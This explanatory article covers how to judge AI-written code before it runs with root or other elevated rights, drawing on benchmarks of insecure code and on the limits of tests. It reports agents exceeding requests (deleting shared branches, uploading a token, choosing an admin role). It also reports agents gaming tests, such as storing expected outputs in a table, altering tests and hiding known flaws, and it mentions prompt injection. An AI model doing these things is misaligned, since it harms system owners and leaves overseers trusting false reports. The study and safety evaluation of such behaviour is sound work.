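# How to decide whether AI-generated code is safe to run with elevated privileges

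## What does it mean to run code with elevated privileges, and what has to be decided?

Every program runs with a set of rights that determine what it may read, change and control. Most programs need few rights. A text editor, for example, only needs to open the files of the person using it. Other programs need far more. A backup tool has to read every user's files, and an installer has to replace parts of the system. These programs run with elevated privileges, meaning rights beyond those of an ordinary program. AI models now write a growing share of software, and some of it runs as administrator or with the passwords of a live business system. Someone has to decide whether that is safe, preferably before the code runs.

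### What a privilege is

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *privilege* as a right to access an otherwise restricted object or resource. The holder can be a person or a program.

The clearest example is the administrator account, which is called root on Linux, the operating system of most servers. According to the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*, root's processes "bypass all kernel permission checks", so a program that root starts can overwrite or delete almost any file on the machine, whoever owns it. NIST's *privileged user* entry describes the holder of such an account as "authorized (and therefore, trusted)". Giving a program root's rights likewise means trusting it, even if nobody has checked whether that trust is justified.

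The kernel, the core of the operating system, performs the checks that root bypasses. Code can also run inside the kernel, as many device drivers do. No higher layer can block what that code does, and a crash there can stop the whole machine.

Other privileges have little to do with the operating system. A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. For example, a nightly billing job might log in to the customer database under its own account. The job can then read every customer's record, even if it can do almost nothing on its own machine. An API token is a secret string that a program sends with its requests to an online service to show that it is allowed to make them. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) describes a similar idea, an "unforgeable ticket" that is enough to prove the holder's right to enter. A token is weaker than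 such a ticket because anyone who gets a copy can use it.

A cloud role is a named set of permissions over the computers, storage and accounts that a company rents from a cloud provider. One role may allow its holder to read the bills and another to delete everything the company runs. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a near miss inside the AI company Anthropic. A user asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent (an AI model that writes code, runs commands and reads the results in a loop), to set up read-only access to billing. The agent picked a role with full administrative control over the account, and an automated check caught the mismatch.

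The billing request broke the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in the same 1975 paper. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job requires. They argued that this limits the damage an accident or error can do and leaves fewer programs to audit when misuse is suspected.

Linux's developers later applied the principle to root. Since version 2.2, the system has divided root's power into separate units. An administrator can, for example, let a program override file permissions without letting it load code into the kernel. An attacker who takes over a program with one or two of these units can do less harm than one who takes over a program running as root. But one unit includes so many powers that it could be called "the new root", according to the Linux manual, and many privileged programs require it.

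### Two routes to a privileged process

AI-written code can gain these rights through a codebase. A developer asks a coding agent for a feature, the agent writes it, and the code goes into a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues and automated tools can examine before anyone merges it. The program receives its service account or root rights only when somebody later deploys it. Its first privileged run may come days after the agent wrote the code, and it may then run many thousands of times on inputs that nobody anticipated.

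The other route has no such interval, because the agent writes a command or short script in the middle of a task and runs it at once. The code usually runs with the rights of the person who started the session, which can include access to any tokens stored in configuration files and any cloud accounts that person is logged in to. It may run only once, and perhaps nobody will ever read it.

Claude Code has a permission check on each action between writing code and running it. By default, it originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace that default, for most individual and team plans, with an automated check by a second AI model. Users can also switch the checks off, and Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses them. Anthropic's documentation lists some actions that no mode approves automatically,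 although in the bypass mode the user can turn off even the prompt for dangerous deletion commands.

When agents run commands themselves, the incidents look different from ordinary software bugs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on an internal log in which agents deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a production database, the live one that a business depends on. Agents elsewhere have deleted such databases. All of these commands could have been free of bugs. A deletion command that is harmless on a test machine can do serious damage on a shared one, so whoever judges it has to know the state of the machine and what the user asked for, as well as the text of the command. Reviewers of deployed code at least have a fixed program to examine.

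The same code can take more than one route. For example, an agent may write a clean-up script, run it immediately under a developer's account, and then commit it to run every night as root.

### Mistakes, vulnerabilities and deliberate harm

Code can be unsafe even when nobody means harm. In an honest mistake, a program or command does damage in ordinary use because its author misunderstood something. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test copy. The company separately lists overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would have approved, for instance by using a credential it came across. The distinction matters little to the machine's owner, who suffers unintended harm either way.

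A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can use to make a program do what its owner forbids. The intent to misuse the program comes from the attacker, and the program may run for years without harming anyone until an attacker finds the input that triggers the flaw.

Deliberate misbehaviour means that the code or command serves a purpose other than the owner's from the start. Anthropic describes two causes. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and the agent that reads them begins to work for the attacker. The other is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see misaligned models in practice, though it tests each release for them. That statement dates from the time of its Claude 4.6 models, which it has since replaced, so it is weak evidence about newer ones.

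Mistakes, vulnerabilities and deliberately harmful code call for different evidence. Ordinary use tends to reveal mistakes, though sometimes only after they have done serious damage. It is weak evidence about vulnerabilities, because ordinary users don't send hostile input. Code written to do harm may behave perfectly while someone is watching.

### A document importer that runs as root

Suppose a company uses a program to import documents. Users upload an archive, a single file that bundles many others, and the program unpacks it into a dedicated directory. A coding agent wrote the program, and it runs as root, perhaps because someone wanted it to assign each unpacked file to the right owner. It handles ordinary archives correctly. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar importer, without the root rights, as an example of code with a flaw that a check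 of functionality cannot catch.

The flaw is in how the importer uses the names of the files in an archive. It joins each name to the path of its own directory to work out where to write the file. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one level", so an attacker can build an archive in which a name contains enough of these steps to lead out of the importer's directory and into another. If the importer does not check the resulting path, it writes the attacker's file there. MITRE's *CWE-22*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, calls the general weakness path traversal. The archive version is better known as Zip Slip, and *Zip Slip Vulnerability*, a page by the security company Snyk, lists seven archive formats besides zip that it can affect.

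The same importer code can do more or less damage depending on the rights it runs with. Under an ordinary account, the kernel would block it from writing the stray file in most places, and the attacker could damage little beyond what the importer itself owns. Under root, the attacker can replace almost any file, including programs that the machine will later run. Google's Android Developers page *Zip Path Traversal* warns that the flaw can lead to the execution of the attacker's code.

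Programmers have long known of the problem and still get it wrong. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) traces it through plexus-utils, a library widely used to build Java software. In 2016 the project's maintainers added a check that stopped the reported attack, but it had a gap that they didn't close for more than nine years. AI models make similar mistakes. In a case study from *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025), a model wrote code to unpack an archive with no check at all. Given the raw warning from an automated scanner, it cleaned up the file names but still didn't test where each file would be written. The model added the right check only when the warning came with an explanation of the weakness.

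The importer's author also cannot rely on a standard library alone to unpack archives safely. Since version 3.14, Python's unpacking function has by default refused files that would land outside the destination, according to the *tarfile* documentation. The documentation still warns against unpacking archives from untrusted sources without inspecting them first, because none of the available filters blocks every dangerous feature.

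### Working code and secure code

The importer does what its users ask but is still unsafe. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) distinguishes the two properties involved, functional correctness and security correctness. Functional correctness means that a program behaves as intended on its inputs, in practice the ones its author expects. Security correctness means that secrets stay secret, data stays intact and the service stays up when the program is attacked.

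Saltzer and Schroeder explained why the second is much harder to establish. They called preventing all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement", because showing that a system meets it requires anticipating every threat. They added that normal use will not reveal errors that open an unwanted path, since normal users do not try such paths. For example, unpacking ten thousand ordinary archives does not show how an importer would handle a malicious one.

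Wu and colleagues describe an AI-written program that worked as specified but was insecure. They asked several coding agents to rebuild a missing import service from a specification that covered only its functions. The model Kimi-K3 wrote 207 lines of code and a test with 33 checks, and it found and fixed a fault in the handling of corrupt archives. Despite this care, the service failed all four of the researchers' security tests, though it passed all 14 of their functional tests. The flaw was that the service read uploaded text with a parser that would create any kind of internal object the text named, which gives an attacker a way in. Two other models chose a safe version of the parser and passed all the tests.

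*False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation* (2026) defines false security confidence as the trust a user places in a program because it works, even though it is insecure.

Measuring security alone would be no better. A program that does nothing at all has no vulnerable behaviour to trigger, and it passes every security test. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) therefore scores a candidate program *c* on both counts at once:

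J(c) = F(c) ∧ S(c)

F(c) is true if the program passes every functional test, S(c) is true if it passes every security test, and J(c), the useful result, requires both. Even if J(c) is true, the program may not be secure. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) points out that although failing a security test establishes that there is a vulnerability, passing rules out only the attacks that somebody thought to test for.

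### The decision

Whoever grants the importer its rights has to judge how likely harm is, which depends on both the code and its surroundings. A hostile archive is improbable if archives come only from the company's own scanning room, but if anyone on the internet can upload them, it is sensible to assume that someone will eventually try to upload a hostile one.

How much harm the code could do is a separate question, and the rights it is granted set the upper limit. Saltzer and Schroeder divided security violations into three kinds: reading information without permission, altering it without permission, and preventing authorized users from accessing it. An importer with root rights exposes the machine to all three, while the same importer confined to one directory, with no other files in reach, exposes rather little.

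Another consideration is whether the damage can be undone. Anthropic included this in a scale from 0 to 10, which it used to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A 0 is a fully reversible action within the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. Deleting rows from a production database rates a 7, and a 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as a leak of all its source code. A single number is convenient for grading, but it combines the extent of the harm with its reversibility, which an owner can often influence separately. For example, a good backup limits the loss of a database to a few hours of disruption, but it doesn't help once a stranger has copied the customer list.

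Evidence about the code mostly helps in judging how likely harm is. Functional tests run the program on expected inputs and check whether the results are correct. Security tests attack the running program and check whether forbidden behaviour occurs. Fuzzing runs the program on many generated inputs and looks for crashes and other faults. Static analysis inspects the code automatically without running it. Human or AI reviewers read the code or the proposed command and judge it. Formal verification produces a computer-checked proof that the program meets a precise statement of what it must do, on every input the statement covers. People also cite the AI's success rate, which is the share of past tasks it completed correctly across many different programs. A program already in service also has a run history, which records its past executions and their outcomes.

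Severity and reversibility need different evidence, most of which the owner can get without reading the program. The list of the importer's rights shows the most it can reach, provided the system enforces that list. A trial restore from backup shows how much of a loss the company could recover, provided the importer's rights do not extend to the backups.

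## How often is AI-written code insecure?

Before anyone inspects the document importer, its owner may know only that a coding agent wrote it and that it works. A sensible first estimate of its risk is the share of similar programs that have vulnerabilities. Researchers have measured this share many times, with results from about 6% of functions to 90% of code samples. The Last Secure Code Benchmark (LSCBench), which Wu and colleagues published in October 2026, comes closest to the importer's situation. It tests programs that agents wrote for a user who asked only for features.

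### LSCBench: 450 tasks from real vulnerabilities

Wu and colleagues started from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. They took 115 from public records of security flaws, and five security experts built the other 35 from flaws in their own companies' Java code. For each vulnerability, the researchers removed the code containing the flaw and asked an agent to write it again. They did this at three sizes, making 450 tasks in which the agent had to fill in missing functions, write whole files, or rebuild a larger part of the project, typically about 2,500 lines.

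The agent received a specification of what the code must do and could build and run the project, but it had no access to the functional and security tests used to judge its code. To check these tests, the researchers ran them on the original code before and after its repair. The vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired version had to pass both. The researchers also pasted each repair into the vulnerable code as comments, which don't affect how a program runs, and dropped any task where this version passed the security tests.

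Six agents attempted every task once. Four of them later repeated all the tasks with a one-sentence reminder about security.

| Model | Functional | Functional and secure | Functional and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | not run |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
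| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | not run |

Without the reminder, an owner who accepted each program as soon as it worked would have accepted a vulnerable one about three times out of four.

Success depended heavily on the type of weakness. For memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, 34.3% of attempts were functional and secure. The rate was 23.1% for path traversal, the importer's flaw, and 2.4% for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch something it should not. Wu and colleagues think the rates differ because a careful programmer checks the length of a list as part of writing the loop, whereas other defences depend on a policy that the specification never states.

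In one task, for example, the agents had to restore a function of LocalAI, a program that serves AI models. The function fetches whatever an address points to, including files on the server's own disk. The repaired original reads files from only one directory, but none of the six agents added that limit. GPT-5.6 Sol's version would return the machine's list of user accounts on request. If such a server ran as root, an attacker could use it to read almost any file on the machine.

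The tasks are deliberately harder than everyday programming. Wu and colleagues ranked 536 of the public vulnerabilities by how many files the repair touched, how many lines it changed and how large the project was. They then favoured the hardest in each language while covering every type of weakness. More importantly, every task sits at a spot where the original code was vulnerable, so that code would have scored zero. The 25.1% therefore measures how often the best of the six agents avoided a mistake that somebody had already made in the same place. It is not the share of all AI-written programs that are secure, and it does not show that agents write worse code than people. Even this figure may be too high, because the security tests check only for the known flaw.

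### When the request does not mention security

Wu and colleagues left security out of all 450 specifications because many people who use coding agents describe the features they want, check that these work and rarely read the code. The main results therefore measure how secure agents' code is by default, and agents may be capable of much better.

The reminder asked for code that was also secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. It raised the share of programs that were both functional and secure by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points for three agents, with little change in how many programs worked. These agents could evidently have avoided many of the flaws but did not until asked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely improved, and even GPT-5.6 Sol still failed to produce functional and secure code on more than half the tasks.

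A longer instruction also helped in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026). Two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each built 100 web applications from a plain specification, then built them again with an added paragraph of specific security requirements, such as hashing passwords and validating all user input. Scanners reported about 20 findings per application without the paragraph and 13 or 14 with it. After adjusting for agent, language and task complexity, Andročec estimated the reduction at 35%. Most of the reduction came from fewer simple omissions that web scanners look for, such as missing security headers.

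As a side effect, the paragraph doubled the average number of outside packages per application, from three to a little over six. Serious findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54, but warnings about serious known flaws in packages rose from 198 to 344. Some of the packages were unnecessary, because the agents often added login or session features to applications that had no users. Three packages accounted for all the new warnings, and 12 applications that met the same requirements with other packages had no serious warnings. An outside package normally runs with the rights of the program that loads it, so the owner of a privileged program has to trust that code too.

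The 35% is a reduction in warnings. Andročec did not confirm any warning with a working attack, so the reduction in exploitable vulnerabilities could be larger or smaller.

### Flaws copied from existing code

An agent that adds an importer to an existing project will usually read the code already there. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, a study by researchers at ETH Zurich, tested whether agents copy vulnerabilities from the code they read. In the first experiment, agents wrote a new web service in each of 96 tasks. The project contained either other services with vulnerabilities that could also arise in the new one, secure versions of those services, or no other services. Although the new service did not depend on the existing ones, insecure services lowered the share of correct and secure results by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure services raised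 it by 4.4.

The effect was much larger in the second experiment, where the agents needed the surrounding code to do the job. They filled in missing pieces of real projects written in C and C++, where memory errors are common. The researchers prepared 20 pairs of identical tasks, but similar code elsewhere in the project had the necessary safety check in one version and often lacked it in the other. On average, the five agents' rate of secure code was 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure surroundings. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 also did worse in insecure surroundings. Twenty pairs is a small sample, and the researchers edited some of the surrounding code by hand. But because results differed so much on the same tasks, a single security rate for an agent can only be a rough guide.

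Instructions changed the size of the gap but didn't close it. The gap grew when the researchers told agents to follow the project's style, and shrank when they warned the agents not to bring in bugs from existing code. A general reminder about security also helped, but even with it, GPT-5.6 Sol's code was secure only 68% of the time in the insecure surroundings, compared with 100% in the secure ones.

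When asked to review vulnerable code they had just written, three of the agents identified the specific bug in 69.9% of cases on average. They rarely mentioned it unasked. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the concern in 11.8% of its final messages about vulnerable code, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The researchers requested reviews only of code they knew to be vulnerable, so they did not measure how often the agents would wrongly flag secure code.

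### AI code and human code

People write vulnerable code too. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, August 2025) compared human and AI code using about 507,000 functions that people had written for public Python and Java projects. Three AI models each wrote a version of every function from its description, and a scanner checked the human and AI versions for vulnerabilities.

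In Python, the scanner flagged 5.55% of the human functions and between 5.72% and about 8% of the AI ones, depending on the model. In Java, it flagged 3% of the human functions and between 6.14% and 19.56% of the AI ones. The AI functions were about half as long on average, so the gap per line of code was even larger.

This is reasonable evidence that those models wrote less secure code than the people did, at least as measured by a scanner, but it is weak evidence about current agents. One of the models was a version of ChatGPT from April 2023, and all three wrote isolated functions without seeing the surrounding project or running anything.

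Studies of developers working with AI assistants have had conflicting results. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) describes two of them. Perry and colleagues found that developers with an assistant were more likely to write insecure code, while Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference. Sandoval's participants worked on low-level tasks in C, so that result may not apply to other kinds of programming.

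Even a reliable estimate of how often AI-written code is insecure would not be enough to decide whether the importer should have root access, because code as secure as the average human-written function may still be too risky to run as root.

### Whether newer models are safer

The security company Veracode found in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) that AI models passed its security tests on 56% of tasks, barely up from 55% a year earlier. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68%. Average pass rates by type of weakness ranged from 87% for the choice of cryptographic algorithms to 12% for log injection, in which an attacker inserts false entries into a program's records. Veracode sells code scanning, so it has a commercial interest in finding that AI-written code is insecure. Its figures may still be right, but this is a reason to look for independent measurements.

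Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, followed seven families of models through three successive releases each. They collected 380,800 short programs from 32 models and attacked each program as it ran. In every family, the newest release wrote code that both worked and was secure more often than the first release did, but it still wrote some working code that was insecure. Some of the newest commercial models also made memory and integer errors that their predecessors had avoided.

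The two results are compatible because Veracode averages over many models, more than half of which scored between 50% and 53%, while Santos de Moura and colleagues compare each model with its own predecessors. An owner who switches to a newer model can expect some improvement overall, but not necessarily on the weakness that matters for a particular program.

### Why published rates differ so widely

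The rate of insecure code depends partly on whether researchers test single functions or whole applications, because an application has more places for a flaw. In *SoK*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the same model in the same agent on both. It produced functional and secure code for 91.6% of small functions but only 41.8% of web applications. Much of the drop came from applications that did not work. Among those that worked, 94.8% of the functions and 71.9% of the applications were secure.

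The choice of tasks matters at least as much. In a comparison published in May 2026, Morkonda and colleagues gave seven AI tools 81 requests, each written to invite one of 12 dangerous weaknesses. They found at least one vulnerability in 73% to 90% of each tool's code samples. The tools, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3, were already old by then, but the requests probably explain more of the result than the models' age does. Cotroneo and colleagues tested models of roughly the same age, and the scanner flagged far fewer of the functions those models wrote. Many ordinary functions do nothing that an attacker could exploit. Rates are also lower in code already in public projects. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a scan by Schreiber and Tippe that found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 AI-attributed files.

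Choosing difficult tasks also affects results on the newest benchmarks. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) tested current agents on SusVibes, a collection of feature requests for existing Python projects. The leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about 40% of tasks. The equivalent share on LSCBench was 56% to 75%. Both benchmarks run security tests on the agents' code, so much of the difference probably comes from the tasks.

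Researchers also differ in what they accept as evidence of a vulnerability. Many use a scanner, which looks for suspicious patterns in the code and can miss real flaws or flag harmless code. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a case where the scanner CodeQL found the expected weakness in 18.46% of AI-written samples, while people inspecting the same samples found it in 73.84%. They also cite a study that used a mathematical solver and judged at least 62% of AI-written C programs vulnerable.

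A working attack is firmer evidence of insecure code than a scanner's result. Patir and colleagues note that a scanner's result depends partly on the scanner, whereas whether an attack succeeds is a fact about the program. But attacks also miss flaws, so rates based on them tend to be too low, if anything.

Some counts also depend on a few repeated findings. Morkonda and colleagues reported 995 vulnerabilities in 567 code samples. In about a quarter of these vulnerabilities, the tools had left debugging mode on in a web application. This is dangerous on a public server, but a developer can correct it in one line. Another 436 rested on the judgement of GPT-4o, which the researchers used to look for weaknesses their scanner could not find.

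The best-known figure in this field, that about 40% of AI-written programs are vulnerable, comes from a 2021 study of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. Pearce and colleagues generated 1,689 programs from scenarios built around high-risk weaknesses. The figure is now mainly of historical interest.

### From a rate to one program

The most useful rate for the importer's owner comes from the programs most like the importer. In LSCBench's path-traversal tasks, 26.3% of the working programs passed the security tests. If the importer's developer described only the features, as the users in LSCBench did, the owner has good reason to assume that the flaw is present until someone shows otherwise. The flaw would be less likely if the developer had asked for secure code, or if the project already contained a similar program with the right check. No published rate covers that exact combination,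 and because LSCBench is weighted toward hard cases, its figure may be too low for a simple importer.

The rate does not show whether this importer checks where it writes its files. Reading the relevant lines, or importing a malicious archive in a test directory, would reveal more about that than any average. LSCBench's results also varied widely by task. All six agents produced functional and secure code on 19 of the 450 tasks, and no agent did on 252.

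Programs written for the same task can differ in whether they are secure. In one task, the agents rebuilt a service that runs the operating system's command for attaching a disk. All six versions worked. Four passed the stored settings to the command as separate items, so the system treated them only as data. The other two put the settings into a line of text for the command shell, where an attacker could add a second command. An owner who knew only that two-thirds of the versions were secure couldn't tell which kind was running on the server.

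These rates also cover only vulnerabilities in programs, not damaging commands that an agent runs during a task or intentionally harmful code that a model writes. Someone who lets an agent work directly on a live server needs separate evidence about both.

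## Does passing its tests show that the code is safe?

The document importer's owner will probably receive a report that all its tests passed, because coding agents often write and run tests before they declare a task finished. Unlike a published vulnerability rate, the report is about this particular program. Its value as evidence of safety depends on which inputs the tests covered, who wrote the tests, and whether the agent could see them while it worked.

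### One input under one set of conditions

A test runs a program on a chosen input and uses a rule, called an oracle, to compare the result with an expected one. A unit test does this for a small part of a program, often a single function. A unit test for the importer might pack three ordinary files into an archive, unpack it into an empty directory, and check that the files are there with the right contents.

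If the test passes, the importer handled that archive correctly on that machine, with the rights it had at the time. It will probably handle similar archives correctly too. But a test without a hostile archive doesn't show how the importer would handle one. The importer may also behave differently with more rights. When a developer runs tests under an ordinary account, the kernel may refuse a write that it would allow if the importer ran as root on the server.

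Teams often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the program's code that runs during the tests. Coverage can mislead because it measures only code that exists, and the importer's flaw is a missing check. The faulty line, which joins a file name to the directory's path, runs for every archive, so the ordinary test covers it without revealing the flaw.

The tests of established projects have gaps as well. For *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), researchers replaced human-written changes to open-source projects with AI-written ones and ran the projects' own tests. GPT-4o's changes passed in 124 cases. Inspecting the code by hand, the researchers found incorrect changes that had passed because the tests didn't cover the relevant behavior. In one category of incorrect result, the model had changed nothing.

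### Tests that attack the program

A security test for the importer works the same way but uses hostile input. The tester builds an archive in which one file name points outside the import directory, imports it on a test machine, and checks whether a file has appeared outside that directory. If one has, the importer is vulnerable.

If no file appears, the importer resisted that one archive. It might still accept another form of the attack, as plexus-utils did for more than nine years after its maintainers blocked the reported one. The test may also have passed for the wrong reason, such as the importer rejecting the archive as corrupt before reaching the dangerous line. Running the test on a version with the known flaw, as Wu and colleagues did, guards against this.

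### Fuzzing

Fuzzing tests code with a very large number of generated inputs instead of a hand-picked one. A small program called a harness passes each input to the code under test. The most common fuzzers start from a few sample inputs, alter them, and record which parts of the code each altered version reaches. They keep the versions that reach new code and alter those again. Since nobody writes down the expected output for each input, a fuzzer relies on another sign of failure, usually a crash. Detectors called sanitizers stop the program when it makes a memory error that might otherwise go unnoticed.

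Görz, Schilling and colleagues report in *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2026) that OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, had helped to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities by May 2025.

Fuzzing the importer would probably be a good way to find archives that crash it or make it hang, but it could easily miss the path traversal flaw. Even if the fuzzer happened to generate a hostile archive, the importer would write the stray file and finish normally, so the fuzzer would count the run as a success. *Pipe-Cleaner* (2024) uses the term "crash bias" for fuzzing's tendency to find flaws that cause crashes and miss other kinds.

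A special detector can fix this. Google (2022) reported that an outside contributor had added one to OSS-Fuzz that detects when a program accesses files it should not. *SEMSAN* (Sanft and Toffalini, 2026) describes a more general tool. The tester writes a small program that watches events in the kernel and checks them against a security rule. For the importer, the rule could be that it never writes outside its own directory.

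### When the agent can see the tests

An agent that can run the tests will usually keep changing its code until they pass. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) measured how well the resulting code meets the original request. Its 30 tasks range from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent received a full specification and a set of visible tests, most of which checked a single feature. The researchers then ran held-out tests that the agent had never seen, which combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test checked both in one query.

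For a program *c*, they measured the gap between the two pass rates:

Δ(c) = s_val(c) − s_test(c)

Here s_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes, and s_test is the share of held-out tests that it passes. A program that met the specification would pass both sets, as the reference program did for every task.

Nearly all the agents' programs scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. For Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, the average gap between the two scores was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though never zero. Gaps also grew with task size, although length predicted them only loosely. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks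 over 25,000.

In a few cases, an agent deliberately avoided the work. When OpenAI's Codex was asked to write a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), it stored the expected outputs for the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search procedure chose the table because it passed more of the visible tests.

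More often, the agent built each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between the two scores reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose, but they note that failures like the database's are not deliberate. Some of the gap may exist because the held-out tests are harder. Either way, the visible score overstates how well the program works.

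When the agents could also see tests that combined features, the database gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the compiler gap rose by 25 points.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed every program in the well-known suite of more than 900 tests that its developers had worked toward. On the SpecBench task, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The developers' suite contained only valid programs. An importer tested only on well-formed archives could have the same weakness, with worse consequences if it runs as root.

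Agents can also pass tests through shortcuts that the tests do not examine. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes several, including looking up the original fix online and altering the tests themselves. Across three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software projects, a model used such shortcuts to solve 28.57% of the tasks. After the Qwen team added a check on task quality and monitored the agent's actions, that share fell to 0.56%, while the share solved without shortcuts rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. An owner who relies on test results should therefore run the tests from a copy that the agent could not change.

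### Changes that passed hidden tests and still failed review

An agent that can't see the tests can't fit its code to them, but the tests may still be incomplete. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems in real Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark's two kinds of tests, both hidden from the agent. One kind fails on the original code and passes once a change fixes the problem. The other passes both before and after the change, and checks that nothing else has broken.

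METR recruited four people who maintain three of these projects and asked them to review 296 AI-written pull requests as they would in their normal work. The requests came from five models, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. METR did not tell the maintainers which changes AI had written. They would not have merged about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

Part of that disagreement comes from the reviewers, because maintainers differ in taste and standards. To measure this, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore treated 68% as the highest rate an author could expect and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so an acceptance rate of 34% would become a score of 50%. After this correction, models still scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, compared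 with 35 points before.

The correction is imperfect because the maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes, which were already part of their projects. The agents also had one attempt each, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change after criticism. METR does not claim that agents cannot pass review, and newer models may do better.

Maintainers rejected some changes mainly because they did not solve the problem or had bugs, others because they broke other code, and others because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style.

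The study did not test the changes for vulnerabilities, so neither rejection nor acceptance shows whether a change was secure. Clumsy code can be harmless, and a fix that does not work may leave the program no worse than before. A change that breaks other code is more worrying, especially in a program with root rights. The study shows that code that passes its tests often has problems a knowledgeable reader can see, but it doesn't show how many of those problems an attacker could use.

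### When the same AI writes the code and the tests

Many agents write their own tests. If a model's code is based on a wrong interpretation of the task, its tests may be too. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five models had written for short Python tasks, then had the same models write tests. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them after the faulty code in the same conversation, and 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation with only the task description.

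Neither coverage nor the number of tests explains the difference in faults detected. Most sets of tests covered more than 95% of the code's lines, regardless of how the model wrote the tests. Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to check its own tests nearly doubled the number of tests, but they still detected fewer faults than tests written from the description alone.

A more likely explanation is that the models expected the wrong answers. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, distinguish triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one. It detects the fault only if its oracle also flags the result as wrong. Across 6,066 faults in AI-written code, sets of AI-written tests triggered about a third but detected only 1% to 2%, so the tests often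 accepted wrong output even when their inputs exposed the fault.

These percentages are for difficult faults. Hamidi and colleagues started with 73,785 faulty programs, discarded the 43,272 whose faults were easy to detect, and kept only the hardest fault per task from each model. Ordinary tests would catch many of the discarded faults. The models were also mostly small and inexpensive, so stronger agents may write better tests. However, *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found the same pattern. When models were given buggy code, only about 3% of the tests they wrote exposed the bug.

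The importer's owner would do better to have someone else write the tests, or at least a fresh AI session that is given the requirements but not the code. Even so, if the requirements never mention hostile archives, the tests may not include one. The 33 checks that Kimi-K3 wrote for its import service did not reveal the flaw that all four security tests found.

### What may remain when fuzzing finds nothing

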